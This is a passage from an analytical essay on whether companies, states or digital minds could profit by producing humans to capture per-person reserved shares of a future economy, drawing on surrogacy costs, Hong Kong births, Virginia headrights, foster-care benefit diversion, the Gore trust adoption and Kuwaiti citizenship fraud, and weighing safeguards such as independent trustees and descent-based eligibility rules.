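Shulman and Bostrom, however, have a far richer economy in mind. If it were a million times the size of today's, 0.01% of its output would be a hundred times what the world now produces, or about $1.4 million a year for each of 8 billion people. At 5% interest, a long series of such payments is worth about $28 million today, far more than the $1 million in the running example.

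The cost of producing people would rise too. A woman who receives $1.4 million a year has little reason to carry a stranger's child for $50,000 or to work as a nanny. As long as production depends on human labour, a larger share makes that labour more expensive, which limits the profit. Machines that could carry and raise children would remove this limit. An economy a million times larger than today's would probably have such machines, though they might not raise children well.

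### What a person costs today

Estimates of the cost of surrogacy in the United States vary widely. UT Southwestern, a university medical centre in Texas, puts it at about $150,000. *How Much Does Surrogacy Cost in 2026?* (2026), from the surrogacy agency American Surrogacy, gives a range of $100,000 to more than $200,000. *How Much Does Surrogacy Cost?* (2026), from another agency, Elevate, gives $178,000 to $282,000, and up to $307,000 for foreign clients. The surrogate receives $55,000 to $75,000 of that for a first surrogacy.

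Raising the child costs more than the birth. The loan-comparison company LendingTree estimates that an American couple with a typical income will spend $303,418 over 18 years raising a child, according to CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000*. This estimate includes an average of $29,325 a year for the first five years but leaves out university. The latest official estimate, in the USDA's *Expenditures on Children by Families*, is $233,610 for a child born in 2015.

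The UT Southwestern and LendingTree figures add up to a cost of about $453,000 per person. If the producer captures half of each share, production is profitable only when a share is worth more than $907,000. At $1 million per share, production would be barely profitable, and unlimited competition would add about 800 million people instead of 24 billion.

The $125,000 in the running example therefore depends on production becoming much cheaper. A producer might manage this by operating in a poorer country or raising children in institutions, which could be terrible for the children. The producer could also leave ordinary parents or the state to raise the child, and would then pay only for the birth.

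### Waiting until adulthood

A society could withhold each person's share until age 18. Producers would then wait 18 years for income, while the money they spent producing the person could have earned a return elsewhere. A dollar due in 18 years is worth $0.42 today at 5% annual interest and $0.04 at 20%.

In the running example, the $500,000 that the producer captures from the first person would be worth about $208,000 today at 5% interest, which is still more than the $125,000 cost. At that rate, producers competing without limit would produce about 5.3 billion people instead of 24 billion. At 20%, the same $500,000 would be worth only $19,000 today, so nobody would produce people for their shares. The scheme stops being profitable at about 8%.

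Waiting reduces the present value of a share less if shares grow in the meantime. With interest at 20% and shares growing at 15% a year, the factor over 18 years is 0.46 instead of 0.04. If trustees invest a child's share and hand it over with the returns at 18, the producer may lose almost nothing by waiting. The costs of raising a child are spread over time, so a high interest rate reduces their present value too.

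The government might abolish the entitlement, or the grown child might refuse to cooperate. A 5% chance each year of losing the claim discourages a producer about as much as adding five percentage points to the interest rate. But a waiting period for shares also makes every other child wait, including those whose parents need the money.

### Births in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a good place to see whether people respond when birth brings a valuable entitlement. In July 2001 its highest court ruled that Chinese citizens born in the city are permanent residents, whatever their parents' status. Permanent residency gave a child access to good schools, free medical care and a passport with visa-free entry to more than 100 countries, according to SHINE's *Mainland moms fill HK hospitals*.

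The Legislative Council Secretariat's *Population profile of Hong Kong* (2015) gives the official number of babies born in the city to women from mainland China:

| Year | Father not a permanent resident | Father a permanent resident |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 620 | 7,190 |
| 2002 | 1,250 | 7,256 |
| 2003 | 2,070 | 7,962 |
| 2004 | 4,102 | 8,896 |
| 2005 | 9,273 | 9,879 |
| 2006 | 16,044 | 9,438 |
| 2007 | 18,816 | 7,989 |
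| 2008 | 25,269 | 7,228 |
| 2009 | 29,766 | 6,213 |
| 2010 | 32,653 | 6,169 |
| 2011 | 35,736 | 6,110 |
| 2012 | 26,715 | 4,698 |
| 2013 | 790 | 4,670 |
| 2014 | 823 | 5,179 |

Births to couples without a resident father rose more than fiftyfold in ten years. They totaled about 202,000 from 2001 to 2012, in a city of around 7 million people. The ruling was probably not the only cause. In 2003 China made it easier for mainlanders to visit Hong Kong, and the one-child policy gave some couples another reason to have a baby outside the mainland. But easier travel should also have raised births to mainland women with Hong Kong husbands, whose children could already claim residency through their fathers, and those births were lower in 2011 than in 2001.

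Higher prices did little to reduce the total number of births to mainland parents. From February 2007, public hospitals charged non-resident women HK$39,000 (about US$5,000) for a booked delivery and HK$48,000 for an emergency admission, according to the Hong Kong Health Bureau's *Babies born in Hong Kong to Mainland women*. Deliveries through emergency departments fell by 92% between the first eight months of 2006 and the same months of 2009. But the South China Morning Post's *Mainland births in HK still rising* reported that births to couples who both came from the mainland rose by 17% in the first nine months of 2007, and the annual figure nearly doubled over the next four years. A ban on bookings had a much larger effect. In 2013 the government told all hospitals to refuse bookings from mainland women whose husbands were not permanent residents, and births in that group fell by 97% in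 a year.

Many parents were willing to wait for the benefits. In six surveys between 2007 and 2012, parents of babies whose fathers were not Hong Kong residents expected only about 4% of the babies to stay in Hong Kong after birth. They expected an average of 57% to live there eventually, though the figure ranged from 30% to 68% between surveys.

The Hong Kong figures do not measure how many additional people the ruling brought into existence. Most of these couples probably wanted a child anyway and changed only the place of birth. They also wanted the benefits for their children, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a stranger would create a child to take part of the child's income.

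### Headrights in Virginia

From 1618, anyone who settled in colonial Virginia or paid for another person's passage there could claim 50 acres per person, a right known as a headright. The Library of Virginia's *Research Notes 20* describes this as the colony's main method of acquiring land for almost a century. In the model's terms, the headright was a per-head guarantee. When a sponsor paid for the passage, the sponsor could claim the land instead of the new arrival, so k was close to 1.

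Sponsors and officials soon abused the headright system. According to the Library of Virginia's *Headrights*, a merchant and a ship's captain might both claim land for the same passenger, and some prominent colonists collected a new headright each time they returned from abroad. Holders could also sell their rights. A few merchants, shippers and speculators ended up with large estates, though the system may have been meant to give many immigrants small farms. William Byrd I acquired about 15,000 acres, the amount granted for 300 people, by importing settlers and enslaved Africans, according to Virginia Places' *The Land Companies of Colonial Virginia*.

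Headrights are closer to the reserved-share scheme than the Hong Kong births are, because the sponsor profited from somebody else's arrival. They show that such a reward can attract organised businesses, and that sponsors may care little about the people they bring. But these sponsors moved existing people rather than creating new ones. Many also wanted labour for their tobacco fields, so they might have imported people without the offer of land.

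The double claims suggest that a producer could claim shares for people who don't exist. If faking a birth record costs less than producing a child, a dishonest producer will fake records first. Identity checks would therefore have to come before any rule about parentage.

### Pavel Durov's inheritance

Durov, the founder of Telegram, has at least 100 children through sperm donation and has in effect promised them shares of a fixed pool. In June 2025 he told the French magazine *Le Point* that they would have the same rights to his fortune as the six children he had with partners. Burleigh (2025) calculates in *Billionaire Telegram founder leaves his $14 billion fortune to the 100+ children* that this comes to about $132 million for each of 106 children, who would have to wait 30 years to receive it.

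If $14 billion were available, a 107th child would reduce each share by about $1.2 million and gain a claim to about $131 million. At 5% interest, that claim would be worth about $30 million today. A mother or investor who captured 1% of it would gain the equivalent of about $300,000 today. Conception could cost nothing, because a Moscow clinic has offered free IVF with Durov's sperm to women under 37.

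The real shares may be much smaller. Most of Durov's wealth is in Telegram, which he plans to leave to a non-profit foundation, according to To Vima's *A Russian Billionaire Fights Global Infertility With 100 of His Own Children*. He also owns an undisclosed amount of bitcoin. Progress Educational Trust's *Telegram founder offers free IVF if you use his sperm* reports that he doesn't appear to accept legal or financial responsibility for the children conceived at the clinic.

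After the announcement, many people messaged Durov to say they were his children. This resembles the false claims in Virginia, though some of these people may have been honest, and Durov requires DNA evidence. Nobody has published figures showing whether more women used his sperm after the announcement. The clinic began advertising it in 2024, a year before he promised the inheritance, so the first volunteers can't have been responding to the promise. A former doctor at the clinic told reporters that the volunteers wanted a successful, intelligent father for their child.

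Durov is not a producer in the sense used here, since he plans to give his children money, not take it from them. The case is useful mainly because anyone who wanted to exploit his promise would need his sperm, so he and the clinic can limit the number of claimants. A society that promised a share to every human could not do this so easily.

### Better uses for the money

A digital mind might have no interest in producing humans for their shares. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it could spend money on faster hardware to experience more life in each calendar year, with gains almost proportional to the spending at first. It could also pay for a copy that was ready to work immediately, whereas a human child takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up.

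This objection is strongest when other investments grow quickly and the human share doesn't. In an economy where money doubles every year, $500,000 due in 18 years is worth less than $2 today, so no producer would spend $125,000 to get it. But if the reservation is a fixed percentage of that economy, the share's value also doubles every year, and the delay barely reduces what it is worth today.

A digital mind can have good uses for money and still want to earn more. If producing humans returns four dollars for each dollar spent, as it does for the first person in the running example, a mind that wants faster hardware could produce humans to pay for it. It would lose interest only if something else offered a better return.

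The richest digital minds might still ignore the scheme. If humans hold 0.01% of all resources, capturing all of it would make everyone else only about 0.01% richer. Poorer digital minds, with wages barely above their running costs, would have more to gain but might be unable to pay for a birth. Companies and human owners could have the motive and the money, and it would take only one of them to start the practice.

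A digital mind may have no lawful way to buy votes, or to buy land or natural resources if the law forbids humans to sell their reserved share. A producer who wants control over those things can't get it by investing in hardware, however high the return.

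## How would a producer get hold of a share that belongs to the child?

The share would be the produced person's property, so a producer would gain only the captured fraction, k, which is the part it can divert, charge for, inherit or persuade the person to hand over. Existing law blocks the crudest methods, such as taking the money outright or making a child work off the cost of being born. Other methods are legal, and American state governments have used one of them on tens of thousands of foster children.

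A producer can break even with a small k, the fraction of the child's share it captures. In the running example, where a share is worth $1 million and a person costs $125,000 to produce, the producer recovers the cost of the first person by capturing an eighth of the share. If a share were worth $28 million, capturing less than 0.5% would be enough.

### Managing the child's money

Young children can't manage property, so a parent, a court-appointed guardian or a trustee usually does it for them. A company or a digital mind can't be a parent, but it could choose and pay the parents, or own the firm that acts as trustee.

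Guardians and trustees have to use the money for the child and keep it apart from their own. A court can remove them and make them repay what they took. Stealing the money is therefore risky, but charging fees is much safer. If a trustee charges 2% of the fund every year, the fees consume about 30% of its value by the time the child is 18. On a $1 million share, those fees would be worth roughly $305,000 today, well over the $125,000 cost of production. A trustee could also lend the money to the producer's businesses on easy terms. Courts forbid such self-dealing when they find it, but the child, who has the best reason to complain, may not know the fund exists.

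Child actors have had this problem for a century. Jackie Coogan, a film star of the 1920s, earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million as a boy, and his mother and stepfather spent nearly all of it. He sued in 1938 and recovered about $126,000. California passed a law named after him the following year. The law now makes the earnings the child's own property and requires employers to pay 15% of gross wages directly into a trust account that normally stays locked until the child turns 18. The parents never handle that money, but they can still end up managing the other 85%. A reserved share could be paid entirely into such an account, though somebody would still have to run the account and would charge for it.

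### Charging the child for upkeep

A producer who raises a child pays for food, housing and clothes, and could ask to be repaid from the child's share. American foster care has worked in much the same way.

Some foster children are entitled to federal payments, such as survivor benefits if a parent who paid Social Security taxes has died, or Supplemental Security Income (SSI) if they are disabled and poor. *Children in Foster Care and Social Security Administration Benefits* (Stoltzfus, Davies and Morton, 2021) puts the number receiving such payments at about 27,000 a year, a little over 5% of children in foster care. The Social Security Administration appoints a "representative payee" to manage each child's money. A state agency normally ranks seventh in its order of preference, unless a court has made the agency the child's guardian. Even so, agencies were the payees for 81% of these children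 in November 2020. In the 2018 fiscal year, 38 states and the District of Columbia used about $179 million of the children's benefits to offset their own costs.

The legal basis is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *WA v Keffeler* (2003). Washington State paid foster families, then drew on each child's account every month to repay itself. Care cost more than the benefit, so the account usually stayed empty until the next cheque. In 1995 some of the children sued, citing a federal statute that prohibits transferring or assigning a right to future benefits, or seizing the money by "execution, levy, attachment, garnishment, or other legal process". Washington's courts agreed with the children, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the state.

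They read the statute as barring people from using something like a court order to get the money. The state didn't need one, because it already held the money as payee. It also wasn't collecting a debt, because no law made the children liable for the cost of their care. Federal rules treat spending on food and shelter as being for the child's benefit, so the state had used the money properly, even though it owed the same care to foster children who received no benefits.

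Two footnotes in the ruling are relevant to reserved shares. In one, the justices point out that a state forbidden to reimburse itself could spend the benefit directly on the child and cut its own spending by the same amount. In the other, they reason that a ban on reimbursement would logically apply to parents too, since they also have a duty to support their children, and the justices thought Congress couldn't have wanted that. A legal parent working for a producer could make the same argument.

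The justices also worried that agencies would stop looking for eligible children if they could keep none of the money. Washington had 27 staff doing this work for disabled children, at a cost of $1.9 million a year. This is a reasonable defence of the foster-care system, but it wouldn't apply to a share that every human received automatically.

Some companies help states find foster children who are eligible for benefits. *Consultants Help States Find And Keep Money* (Shapiro, 2021) reports that Alaska wanted to sign up at least 50 more foster children a year and expected them to bring in over $400,000 annually. The state hired a consulting company, Maximus, for about $1,600 per approved child. NPR's *State Foster Care Agencies Take Millions Of Dollars Owed To Children* (2021), an investigation with the Marshall Project, found that Maximus also checked whether a child's payee was a relative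 whom the state could replace. A second firm, Public Consulting Group, described to Florida how it could use data mining to "target" and "score" children. Both companies defended the work as a service to children or to the agencies that care for them, and Maximus said it never took possession of the benefits.

Children often didn't know that an agency was collecting their benefits. Stoltzfus and colleagues conclude that Social Security presumably gave nobody advance notice if the agency was both guardian and payee and the parents had lost their rights. Malerie Shockley was 18, pregnant and living in a tent in Anchorage when a caseworker told her that Alaska had been cashing her disability cheques, worth around $700 a month.

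Reform was slow at first. Maryland passed a law in 2018 that required the state to save money for foster teenagers, and by September 2023 Michigan Public (2023) counted 15 states and cities that had taken similar steps. In December 2025 the federal Administration for Children and Families wrote to 39 governors whose states were still diverting survivor benefits (ACF, 2025). Its parent department, HHS (2026), announced on 16 November 2026 that 41 states had ended the practice and nine had not.

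Some of those reforms may be partial. An earlier federal count, OFA Peer TA's *30 States Have Ended the “Orphan Tax”* (2026), included states that had only "substantially reformed" the practice. Michigan began saving a portion of the benefits in October, according to *Michigan under pressure to end ‘orphan tax’ on benefits for foster youth* (Mencarini, 2026). By then, Justin Kasieta had lost about $18,000 over three years. In November, federal officials were still urging Maryland, which had acted early, to stop the practice (WCBM, *Federal officials urge Maryland to stop diverting foster children's survivor benefits*, 2026).

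The reforms also leave out most of the money. In NPR's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026), Alex Adams, the official who wrote to the governors, estimated survivor benefits at $34 million nationwide. Child Trends, a research organisation, put the total benefits that agencies used in fiscal 2020 at about $165 million. Much of the rest is SSI, which is harder to save for a child because recipients lose eligibility if they own more than a set limit, which was $2,000 at the time of the Supreme Court case.

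While these children were in care, the states took nearly all of their benefits but made no profit, because the benefits covered only part of the cost of care. A producer that charged honestly for upkeep would likewise only recover what it spent raising the child, but recovering that money would make the rest of the scheme much easier. At current American prices, raising a child costs $303,000 and producing the birth costs $150,000. If the child's share were $1 million and upkeep charges repaid the cost of raising the child, the producer would need only 22% of the remaining $697,000 to recover the cost of the birth. A dishonest producer could charge more for upkeep, for instance by housing the child in a building it owned and setting a high rent.

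The foster-care case is evidence about capturing money, not about creating people. The agencies went looking for children who already existed.

### Debts and labour

A producer might try to bill the child for the cost of creating them. But nobody can agree to a debt before being born, and courts in most countries won't enforce an ordinary loan against a minor. A 1956 United Nations convention on slavery also commits its parties to abolish debt bondage. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges their own labour, or that of someone under their control, and the work either doesn't count fairly towards the debt or has no defined limit. A child who had to work until the producer considered the debt repaid would fit that description.

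The ban doesn't cover ordinary debts that adults take on. When a produced person turned eighteen, the producer could offer them a loan for university in return for a percentage of their future income, and they might accept because they had never dealt with anyone else. If they failed to pay, a court could let the producer seize their property, including the reserved share unless the law protected it. Some places, including Singapore, let elderly parents who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their adult children, but a producer rich enough to pay for many births would rarely qualify.

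### Inheriting the share

When a child dies, the parents usually inherit, and in most places a young child can't make a will to prevent it. If reserved shares passed to heirs, a producer who was the legal parent, or who controlled the parents, would have a financial reason to want the child dead. Many legal systems stop a killer from inheriting from the victim, but neglect is much harder to prove than murder.

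Adults can leave their property to anyone, including a company. Companies and digital minds don't age, so they could wait a lifetime to inherit from the people they had produced. The delay would make this a poor investment unless shares grew about as fast as other investments, since a dollar due in 80 years is worth two cents today at 5% interest. A society could make the share lapse at death to remove the incentive, but any money the person had saved from it would still pass to heirs.

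### Selling to the person

A produced person who receives cash may spend it with the producer. Only the producer's profit on those sales counts towards k. If the producer charges $50,000 a year for housing that costs $20,000 to provide, it captures $30,000 a year.

This works best when the person can't shop elsewhere. Some nineteenth-century employers paid workers in tokens that only the company store accepted, and Britain's Truck Acts banned this in many trades. Competition law deals with some modern equivalents. A producer of humans could conceivably create a dependence that no court could undo, for example by engineering people to need a medicine that only it knew how to make.

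Ordinary market power gives a company that already sells to everybody little reason to produce people if the reservation is a fixed pool, because total human income stays the same however many people share it. The company would gain only if the new people spent a larger share of their income with it than existing people do, or paid higher prices. Under a per-head guarantee, every birth brings new income, so a dominant seller would gain even if the new people spent no larger a share with it than average.

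### Loyalty from upbringing

The produced person may want to give the producer money. Many adults support their parents or donate to the church they grew up in, and the law rarely interferes. A court can cancel a gift if the recipient improperly influenced the giver, but usually someone has to complain first, and a giver who feels grateful to the producer is unlikely to do so.

Nobody knows how much a produced person would give their producer. If they gave 10% of the share, as some believers give to a church, the producer in the running example would receive $100,000, which is $25,000 less than it spent. With a $28 million share, 10% would be $2.8 million. But children do quarrel with the people who raised them, and someone who learned they had been created for their income would have a good reason to give nothing.

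### Loyalty by design

With current science, a producer could do little to make a child's loyalty more reliable by choosing the child's genes. Personality depends on many genetic variants with tiny effects, along with upbringing and chance, and no gene could make a person loyal to one company. At most, a producer could hope for a child somewhat more trusting or compliant than average.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is ethical to design digital minds that reliably support human rights and privileges, and how people would react to doing the same to children. Parents already teach their children to respect the family and existing institutions. Shulman and Bostrom think engineering those attitudes into eggs or sperm would probably be more controversial, partly because it happens before birth and so bypasses the child's own mind and will.

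They cite two philosophers who object to this kind of control. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas argues that children can question and eventually reject what their parents taught them, but can't answer back to an intention that somebody built into their genes. They may find it hard to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, or as equals of the person who designed them. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects mainly to the parents' desire for mastery, which makes it harder to accept a child as a gift. He doubts that autonomy is the main issue, because no child chooses their own genes.

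Habermas's objection is weaker if the engineered person later shares the designer's aims. Sandel's objection doesn't depend on how the person feels, and it applies especially to someone who orders a child for the income.

Shulman and Bostrom find engineered preferences easier to defend in digital minds than in humans, for two reasons that a producer of humans could not use. First, a digital mind has no obvious default preferences, so a programmer may have to choose some, whereas a child would develop preferences without anyone designing them. Second, an engineered human might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered preference, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt at disappointing their parents. A designer could perhaps avoid such conflicts in a digital mind.

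The produced person's consent wouldn't be enough to justify transferring their share to the producer. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, but they warn that informed consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered the AI to give it, even if the AI is as capable as a human adult. The same is surely true of a human designed to agree.

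### Directing votes

A guardian can't vote for a child, and bribing voters is illegal in most democracies. A secret ballot also makes it hard for a buyer to check how somebody voted. So a producer who wants the children's votes, as Mitsutoki Shigeta reportedly did, must rely mostly on loyalty or persuasion.

The producer can gain votes even if some of the people it produces are not loyal. In a contest between two candidates, if 700 of 1,000 produced people vote as the producer wishes and 300 vote for the opponent, the producer's candidate gains a net 400 votes. If they split evenly, the producer gains nothing.

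Bostrom and Shulman warn that once digital minds that "reliably support any cause" can be mass-produced, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The danger from produced humans would be smaller and slower to arrive. It would be most serious in a small electorate, or if a state produced the children and also controlled their schools and news.

### Making the share harder to capture

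A society could make the share non-transferable, so that nobody could sell it, borrow against it, leave it to an heir or lose it to a creditor. That would block most claims through debt or inheritance, but who holds the money matters at least as much. Foster children's benefits had similar protection, and states still used them because the states received the payments.

The holder should therefore be an independent trustee that neither the parents nor the producer chooses or pays. It could tell children what they own as soon as they are old enough to understand, and pay for a lawyer if they wanted to challenge a decision. Its fees would need to be low, because an annual fee of 2% takes 30% of a fund over 18 years, while a fee of 0.1% takes less than 2%. One drawback is that an official would also control the money of children in ordinary families. If that control continued into adulthood,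 the trustee would also be treating competent adults like children.

Providing the share in kind rather than in cash would make it harder to divert. A person might receive a home, medical care and access to land, none of which they could sell or rent out. But this raises the substitution problem from the Supreme Court's footnote, because the producer no longer has to pay for housing and medical care that the child gets free. In-kind benefits would therefore lower k but also lower the cost of raising a child, and the scheme could remain profitable if the producer had any other way to collect. The society could avoid this by withholding the benefits until adulthood, but then children in poor families would go without them as well.

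Even with all these protections, k would probably not reach zero. An adult with a free home can afford to give away more of their wages. The extra amount can't exceed what they would otherwise have spent on housing and the other benefits, however valuable the share is on paper. A state that produced people could also tax them, and no trustee could prevent it.

### Producers who want something other than money

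These protections do little to deter a producer that isn't after money. Suppose the producer values a person's existence, vote or friendship at b dollars. It will produce the first person if b plus the part of the share it captures is greater than the cost. If b alone exceeds the cost, it will go ahead even when k is zero.

A government might want soldiers, a religious movement might want members, and a digital mind might want human allies who could speak for it in a human legislature. A producer might also believe that the world is better with more happy people in it. A well-protected share attracts that kind of producer, because the producer pays for the birth and childhood and the reservation then supports the person for life. If the trustee guards the money well, the person is likely to have a better life, and the producer gets more of what it wants for each dollar it spends.

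In a fixed pool, everyone else's share shrinks just as much whatever the producer's motive, even if no producer ever receives a cent.

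## Would a rule based on descent keep produced people out?

Protecting a produced person's money doesn't help the other people who share a fixed pool, so a society might try to stop produced people from qualifying. The obvious tool is a *descent-based rule*, which makes a person eligible because a parent or ancestor was eligible. Bostrom and Shulman's "incumbent humanity" could be read this way.

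A rule based on descent would stop very few producers, because produced people have human ancestors like everybody else. A rule about parentage can be more useful for deciding where a child's share comes from. If it comes out of the parents' shares, a hundred extra children take nothing from strangers, and the producer loses most of the profit. But children in large families then get little, and children without parents may get nothing.

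The word "parent" covers several relationships, and a law could use any of these tests:

- Genetic: who supplied the egg and the sperm?
- Gestational: who carried the pregnancy?
- Legal: whom does the law recognise as a parent, often because that person intended to raise the child?
- Place of birth, which some countries use instead of ancestry.

In an ordinary family the answers usually go together. A producer can arrange each one separately.

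### Genetic parents

If every living human is eligible when the reservation begins, a child produced from any donor will pass a genetic test of descent. If the share belongs to one nation, the producer needs donors from that nation, but only a few once laboratories can make eggs.

The donor might not even know. People shed skin cells and hair wherever they go, and if laboratories learn to turn such cells into eggs or sperm, a producer could use them to create a child without the person's consent. The child would still be that person's genetic descendant.

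A stricter rule could require the genetic parent to be the legal parent too. That would exclude adopted children and some children conceived with donated eggs or sperm. The producer could still satisfy the rule just by paying one eligible man to supply the sperm and sign the birth certificates.

A person grown from a wholly synthetic genome would have no genetic parents in the usual sense, but would probably still pass a DNA test of descent. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a laboratory-made genome of about a million letters into a bacterium. A human genome has about three billion, and nobody is known to have built one. DNA tests compare sequences, so if a laboratory copied half the sequence from one eligible person and half from another, the test would show two eligible parents. The person would fail only if the sequence were unlike any family's, and a producer has no reason to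 write such a sequence.

A society could instead exclude anybody whose DNA came from a machine, whatever its sequence. Finished DNA doesn't show where it came from, so officials would need reliable records of how each embryo was made. The rule might also exclude a child whose parents used synthetic DNA to replace a lethal gene.

### The woman who gives birth

A gestational test would make a child eligible only if an eligible woman had carried the pregnancy. Children of paid surrogates would pass, so the test would not stop anything a producer can do today. But it would exclude everyone gestated entirely in an artificial womb, and most of those people might be the wanted children of ordinary parents. In *The Artificial Womb on Trial*, Baron (2025) says the likely users include infertile couples, same-sex couples and single men who would otherwise look for a surrogate. Some women would also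 want to avoid the risks of pregnancy. Baron cites an American study that found unexpected complications in nearly half of all pregnancies, and in 29% of those that had seemed low-risk. If a share were worth $1 million, a child would lose that much because the mother had used an artificial womb to protect her health.

Partial artificial wombs would force lawmakers to set a minimum length of pregnancy. A minimum of 30 weeks would disqualify many premature babies. With a minimum of 22 weeks, a producer could use surrogates for 22 weeks and machines for the rest.

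The test's one advantage is that it would keep producers dependent on scarce surrogates even after a full artificial womb existed. This might work well to limit mass production, but the test would treat two children with the same parents differently because one of them was gestated in a machine.

### Legal parents and front parents

A legal-parent test suits the way people form families, since it covers adopted and donor-conceived children. It is also the easiest test to pass with money, because a producer can pay an eligible human to become a child's legal parent. This *front parent* signs the surrogacy contract, appears in court, and then hires the nannies and appoints the trustee that the producer recommends.

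American surrogacy law wouldn't necessarily stop someone from producing many children through surrogacy. The Uniform Parentage Act is a model law that several states have adopted in some form. Its 2017 version requires an intended parent in a surrogacy agreement to be at least 21, have a medical evaluation, consult a mental-health professional and have a lawyer, but it doesn't limit how many children one person may have this way. A judge may become suspicious of someone who has many, as happened with Xu Bo, but a producer can make that less likely by recruiting many people to act as the intended parents.

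The producer could afford to pay front parents well. In the running example, the first produced person brings a profit of $375,000, so a fee of $100,000 for the signature would still leave $275,000. The bigger difficulty is that the producer would have to trust the front parent. The law gives authority over the child to the parent, and a court is unlikely to enforce a secret promise to use that authority for a company's benefit. The parent could therefore take the fee, keep the child and dismiss the producer's trustee.

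### Place of birth

A producer can satisfy a place-of-birth rule by choosing where to put the clinic. The Hong Kong births show how readily people travel to meet such a rule, and with an artificial womb, no pregnant woman would have to enter the country. If the reserved share is global, nearly every birthplace qualifies. A national rule would also exclude a baby born while its two eligible parents were abroad.

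### When no human meant to be a parent

If a company grew a child in an artificial womb without using a front parent, it would be unclear under existing law who the parents are, because the law's basic rules assume a pregnant woman.

In English law, the woman who carries a child is the legal mother at birth, even if the egg came from someone else. If no woman carries the child, the child has no mother under that rule. Under the Uniform Parentage Act, a parent must be an individual, so neither a company nor a digital mind could qualify. The act also defines assisted reproduction as a way of causing pregnancy other than by sexual intercourse. Using a machine to gestate a child arguably causes no pregnancy, so the provisions that make consenting adults the parents, and the one that protects egg and sperm donors from becoming parents, might not apply. A court could then decide that a donor is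 the legal parent, even if the donor had expected no contact with the child.

Baron explains that bioethicists disagree about whether to call a human developing in an artificial womb a fetus, a premature newborn or a "gestateling", and about whether the law should count it as a child.

A California case shows how a court might fill the gap. John and Luanne Buzzanca arranged for a surrogate to carry an embryo that was genetically unrelated to either of them, then separated before the birth. The trial court concluded that the baby, Jaycee, had no lawful parents. In 1998 an appeals court reversed and held that the Buzzancas were her parents, because she would never have been born if they hadn't agreed to the procedure.

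The same reasoning would make a human producer the parent of the people he or she produced. It is harder to apply to a company, because the employees who ordered the births were doing a job, and a judge might hesitate to make one of them the parent of hundreds of children. Without a legal parent, a child would probably become a ward of the state, like an abandoned baby. A legal-parent test would then exclude this child but admit one whose producer had hired someone beforehand to be the legal parent.

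### An ex-husband as a grandson

People have already manufactured a descendant to get more from a fixed pool. The case went to Delaware's highest court.

Wilbert and Genevieve Gore founded the company that makes Gore-Tex. In 1972 they set up a trust for their grandchildren with stock equivalent to 7,000 of the company's shares. They had already given each of their five children 3,900 shares, and they wanted the trust to even out what each grandchild could expect from both sources. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Otto, et al v. Gore, et al* (2012) sets out the formula:

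1. Add the children's 19,500 shares to the trust's 7,000, which makes 26,500.
2. Divide by the number of grandchildren. With 19, the target is about 1,395 shares each.
3. Assume that each grandchild will inherit an equal part of a parent's 3,900 shares.
4. Use the trust to make up the difference.

Four of the Gores' children had four children each, so those grandchildren could each expect 975 shares from their parents and 420 from the trust. Susan Gore had only three sons. The formula was based on each son inheriting 1,300 shares from her, which left 95 for each from the trust, but she no longer had most of her shares.

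One of the sons, Nathan Otto, worked out in 2002 what a fourth child would do:

| | Trust shares for each of Susan's children | Trust shares for each other grandchild | Total for Susan's branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 grandchildren | 95 | 420 | 285 |
| 20 grandchildren | 350 | 350 | 1,400 |

The Global Legal Post's *Adoption scheme* values a share at around $66,000. At that price, a fourth child would bring Susan's branch about $74 million more and cost each of the 16 cousins about $4.6 million.

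Nathan suggested that Susan adopt her granddaughter, but her former husband, Jan C. Otto, objected. In March 2003 Nathan asked his grandmother to change the formula, and she refused. Two weeks later Jan joked that Susan could adopt him. Susan adopted him in Wyoming that July, when he was 65, and the family didn't tell her siblings until after Genevieve Gore died in 2005. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Trust for Grandchildren of Wilbert L. and Genevieve W. Gore* (2011) quotes a letter in which Nathan had warned his mother that a secret adoption would probably lead to a lawsuit.

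The siblings won. The trust's definition of "child" included adopted children, but it didn't define "grandchild", so the judges considered what the Gores had meant. In a 1972 memo the couple had wanted to wait "so that all our Grandkids are born", which suggested that they were thinking of children growing up in a family. The Delaware Supreme Court also looked at the purpose of the adoption. Susan had testified that its only purpose was to even out the trust, and the secrecy suggested that she and her sons knew they were defeating her mother's wishes. The judges assumed that the adoption was valid in Wyoming but held that it didn't make Jan a grandchild under the trust.

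A public scheme could copy this approach and disregard parent-child relationships created only for money. It would work best against fake relationships between adults. If Susan had hired a surrogate and raised the baby, their parent-child relationship would have been real, whatever her original motive. The judges were also interpreting a private document whose authors had left letters about their intentions. Officials deciding millions of claims would rarely have a witness who admitted the motive.

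The case also shows that someone who claims resources on another's behalf can keep them. Jan had promised to pass whatever he received to the grandchildren. Five days after the adoption he began to think about keeping it, and by the end of 2004 he had decided to keep all the income. By then, or soon after, Susan and her sons had paid more than $289,000 of his legal expenses.

### False children in Kuwait

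In Kuwait, people have sold places in citizens' families. A Kuwaiti father passes on citizenship automatically, but a mother can do so only in limited circumstances, such as after an irrevocable divorce or when the father is unknown. Citizens have access to government jobs, free schooling, housing benefits and loans of up to 70,000 dinars (about $228,000).

Kuwait Times' *Syrian paid KD 22,000 to get Kuwait pass* reports that a Syrian father agreed in 2007 to pay 22,000 dinars to add his twin sons to a Kuwaiti's family file, or about $36,000 per child at the 2026 exchange rate. Al Amir, in *Kuwait jails soldier for seven years over fake citizenship case*, describes a man who paid 35,000 dinars to become another man's son on paper and then received more than 105,000 dinars in salaries, loans and other benefits. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him 316,000 dinars.

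The files could become very large, because each false child could later register children too. Arab Times' *999 People Exposed in Kuwait's Biggest Citizenship Scam* (2025) describes a man who became a citizen in 1967 by posing as another citizen's brother. He registered 31 children, but DNA tests later found that only ten were his. One of the others added four invented names, apparently to sell them. Investigators linked 999 people to the file, and salaries for the adults alone cost the state more than 4.5 million dinars a year. In another case, 440 people obtained citizenship under one dead man's name (Ata, in *Kuwait uncovers largest citizenship fraud in history*).

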